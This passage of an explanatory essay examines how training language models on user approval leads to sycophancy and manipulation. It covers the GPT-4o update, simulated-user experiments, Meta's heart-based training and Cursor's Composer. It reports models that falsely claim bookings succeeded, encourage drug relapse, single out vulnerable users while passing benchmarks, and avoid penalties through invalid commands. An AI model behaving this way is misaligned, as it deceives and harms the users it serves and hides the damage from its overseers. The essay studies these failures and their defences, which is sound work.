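4. Affecting them sometimes wins more approval than serving her better, and the learner comes across ways to do it during training.

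If all four conditions hold, training can favour changing the user over serving her, even if nobody intends this and the learner has no plan to do it.

Suppose an assistant books flights and one booking in ten fails. Users can't see whether a booking went through. They approve of 90% of the replies that report success and 20% of the replies that admit a failure. An honest assistant gets approval 83% of the time. If an engineer halves the number of failures, its approval rate rises to 86.5%. An assistant that always reports success gets approval 90% of the time, even if no one reduces the failures.

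This problem differs from misreading honest feedback. The corridor trainer's approval was sincere, and interpreting her presses better stops the robot from looping. In the booking example, the learner predicts the user's approval perfectly, but that approval rests on a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related point about an idealised reward model with unlimited data and exact optimisation. It concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure to model them, so a more accurate reward model would not remove it.

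Making the learner myopic does not help either. A discount factor of 0 stopped TAMER from going round a loop to collect future praise, but a user reads a reply before she rates it, so the learner can influence her and receive the reward in the same turn.

Researchers use several names for the resulting behaviour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which covers flattery and agreement with a user's mistakes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "feedback gaming", which also includes deception. It reserves "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a user, such as changes in her values.

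### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

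OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

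The argument from influence predicts this change, but the change alone doesn't show how much of it came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new signal.

The accounts are more informative about testing. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such tests included thumbs ratings among their measures, and if training has raised approval by making replies more agreeable, measuring approval again will only confirm the increase. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later described this as the wrong decision.

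OpenAI restored the old version, but most of the other measures it announced were promises. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the argument under controlled conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, selected those with especially good or bad ratings, and made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds.

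| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: she wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use | Support for her wish | To encourage her |
| Booking: the booking tool returns an error that she can't see | A reported success | To claim success, or to talk her out of booking |
| Advice: she is unsure whether to try something harmful | Whatever leads her to try it, since she then enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
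| Politics: her question reveals her opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The highest-scoring replies often contradicted the model's safety training, and the model found them only through random variation in its own replies. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. In the therapy and politics cases, each conversation lasted a single turn, which confirms that the learner doesn't need to look ahead.

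Therapy users are unlikely to all reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated that test with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users would reward it, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else. The prompt described these users as gullible or dependent, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on that wording.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours such targeting. Suppose sensible users approve of 80% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones, while vulnerable users approve of 20% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, honest replies to everyone get 78.8% approval and harmful replies to everyone get 11.6%. Giving harmful replies to the vulnerable users and honest ones to the rest gets 80.2%. This is only 1.4 percentage points more than honesty towards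 everyone, so a company watching its average rating would hardly notice, even though vulnerable users now get harmful replies instead of honest ones. A personal model for each user would make targeting even easier, because it would not need to distinguish vulnerable users from the rest.

Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the change, because the trained models scored no worse than before. The scores showed no difference when 2% of the users were vulnerable. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason privately before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

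The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training will teach a model to exploit users who reward harmful behaviour, if such users exist. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users respond this way. They admit that the advice case, in which harmful acts reliably lead to a good experience, is unrealistic. An experiment with real people would have raised ethical problems, because it would have involved giving vulnerable users harmful advice.

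### Hearts and farewells at Meta

A study at Meta involved real users, in milder circumstances. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot, which only about one reply in a thousand receives. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from users.

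| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain (p = 0.034), because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many. Han and colleagues say in their summary that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, but their figures show helpfulness falling by about 16% at the higher weight.

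The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. People tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The users' feedback was honest, but the reward model credited the farewell with approval that may have been meant for the whole conversation. This is an old credit assignment problem, which also occurs when a key press arrives after the robot's next move.

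The other visible change was a more cheerful, "bubbly" tone, and the argument from influence may apply to it. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Heart counts can't show whether a reply won approval by improving the user's mood without being more useful, or whether the user was looking for company, wanted a warmer reply and got one.

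Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with later use. When new users gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of the chatbot's replies, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who like a chatbot will both send hearts and come back. Coming back is also a doubtful measure of benefit, since users who have become dependent on the system come back too.

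### Feedback from programmers at work

Cursor, which sells a code editor, trains its coding assistant Composer on customers' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs its own tests on the result and releases it again. In an A/B test, the proportion of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and the proportion of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these results about its own product, without sample sizes or margins of error.

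The account describes two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties. At first the company discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers responded by counting these commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

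Both tricks exploited the rules that turned behaviour into rewards, without changing what a programmer believed about her code. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, and that if the reward truly captures what they want, a higher reward means a better model. Programming suits this argument unusually well because a user can run the code, but she may still keep an edit with a fault she hasn't found.

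An earlier result from Cursor shows that a measure of approval can improve without users getting more help. The company reported that a new version of Tab, its code-completion tool, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users gained mainly by having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss. That is a real benefit, but a learner rewarded for acceptance rate alone could go further and make suggestions only when it was certain.

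### How noisy follow-up messages are

A message such as "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" contains more information than a heart reaction. Jin and colleagues and the OpenClaw-RL project both trained on such messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives reasons for caution.

The first difficulty is recognising feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in a set of conversations by hand and compared their labels with a language model's. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people trying to get round a model's safety rules, who praised it when it complied. A learner that treated this praise as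 a reward would learn to comply more often. The praise is sincere and involves no deception, but it conflicts with other people's safety.

Liu and colleagues then tried learning from complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or starting again from the original request, and trained two small models on the rewrites. When the conversations came from WildChat, use of the complaints raised one model's score on a benchmark of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. But it lowered that model's score on a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests from 27.97 to 23.38, and the other model's from 51.66 to 31.80. One explanation they offer is that learning to guess what users left unsaid makes a model worse at following requests that are already clear.

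Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took 500 good answers to difficult questions and made four faulty versions of each, for example by reversing a condition in code. They then asked models to revise these 2,000 versions with or without a simulated user's feedback. They also used 1,000 real conversations.

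| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

These figures come from tests in which the feedback on planted errors explained how to fix them. In a smaller test, feedback indicating only that something was wrong still raised the fix rate, by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

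Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which revision was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. Models were also worse at judging answers that they could not have repaired without help. If AI judges miss the same problems as the models they assess, a developer who replaces users with AI judges will lose the most valuable feedback.

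The results for planted errors are solid, because the researchers knew what the error was. For the real conversations, another model classified whether each revision had addressed the user's complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Defining success as addressing the complaint is also risky, because if a user insists that a correct date is wrong, a reply that gives in to her counts as a fix. The study improved individual replies but didn't train a model, so it doesn't overturn the training results of Liu and colleagues, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training.

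### Why not simply stop using it

A developer could make the argument's first premise false by never training on users' approval. Williams and colleagues favour this and say they don't advocate optimising for user feedback. The model would still be trained on the approval of paid annotators, who can also be fooled, but it normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, and can't target the vulnerable 2%.

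Discarding user feedback would lose information that nobody else has. An annotator can't tell whether an artificial arm feels right to its wearer or whether a reply solved the user's actual problem. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, the model that predicted hearts also forecast how real users would respond to ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. A developer can use feedback to find faults and compare versions without training the model to maximise it. This gives only partial protection, because repeatedly releasing whichever version earns the most hearts is a slow form of training on approval.

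Complaints seem safer to learn from than praise because they often identify something an independent check can confirm. But users also complain about honest bad news. In the booking experiment, the simulated users tended to punish the assistant for mentioning the error, so a learner that avoids complaints would learn to hide the error. Someone has to find out what a complaint was about before the learner treats it as evidence of a fault.

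### Limiting the influence of approval

**Mixing signals and capping their weight** also weaken the premise that the learner maximises approval. Meta's experiment is the best evidence that the size of the weight matters. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells, and helpfulness fell by less than 5%. They found the right weight by trying several, a method that works only for side effects that somebody is measuring. OpenAI's update also had other reward signals, but they failed to restrain sycophancy once the balance between signals shifted. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule in which predicted hearts count only when the helpfulness score is already high, so a needless "bye" would earn no reward even if it attracted many hearts.

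**Delayed judgement** is meant to make approval depend on what actually happened rather than on what the user believes when she gives it. In the booking example, suppose the system asks for her rating after the date of the flight, and nobody approves of a false report of success. Always claiming success then wins approval 81% of the time, compared with 83% for honesty, and repairing the booking tool is again the best way to improve. This works only if she eventually learns the truth, and a person whom an assistant has talked into a bad decision may defend it for years.

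OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction could mean asking a user about a reply later, when she has better information, or rewarding the learner for the sum of her approval over months. Rewarding the sum gives the learner credit for changing her in lasting ways. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves, though their own attempts with up to ten turns were too unstable to test this. Han and colleagues found that long-term measures such as retention can be much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are.

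**Penalising agreement** is meant to cancel the extra approval that agreement brings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calls this relatively straightforward if a reliable detector of agreement exists, but leaves open whether it sacrifices other benefits of training on preferences. Users are often right, so too large a penalty can favour inaccurate replies. Suppose agreement adds 0.2 to a reply's score whether or not the user is correct, and accuracy adds 0.5. A penalty of 0.2 removes the bias, but with a penalty of 0.8, wrongly contradicting the user would score higher than correctly agreeing.

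**Filtering the training data** addresses the last premise by removing harmful ways of winning approval before the learner is rewarded for them. Williams and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, review conversations and remove harmful ones. They tried several versions of this filter, and it often reduced the harm. In the booking case, it stopped false claims of success, but the model began to do something less obvious, questioning whether the user should travel at all, for instance because of the weather. Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy model kept encouraging harm, while its scores on the safety benchmarks improved.

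**An AI judge in place of the user** has no mood for the learner to improve, but someone must still decide what it should reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) investigates whether a judge's instructions can themselves lead to sycophancy when they are written by a language model to promote kind or considerate behaviour. It cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A judge that rewards warmth could therefore repeat what happened with the hearts, even if no user clicks on one.

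**Separate audits** don't change what the learner maximises, but they can stop a release. They have to measure something other than approval, which OpenAI's A/B test did not do. Auditors also have to look beyond averages. According to Anthropic figures that Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An auditor who saw only the overall rate would miss these differences, though the figures don't show whether training on approval caused the sycophancy.

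Targeted behaviour is even harder to find, because a general test may never include the kind of user who triggers it. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data. In their experiments, a language model could recognise open encouragement of drug use in these conversations, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice cases. Outside auditors can inspect the conversations only if the developer shares them.
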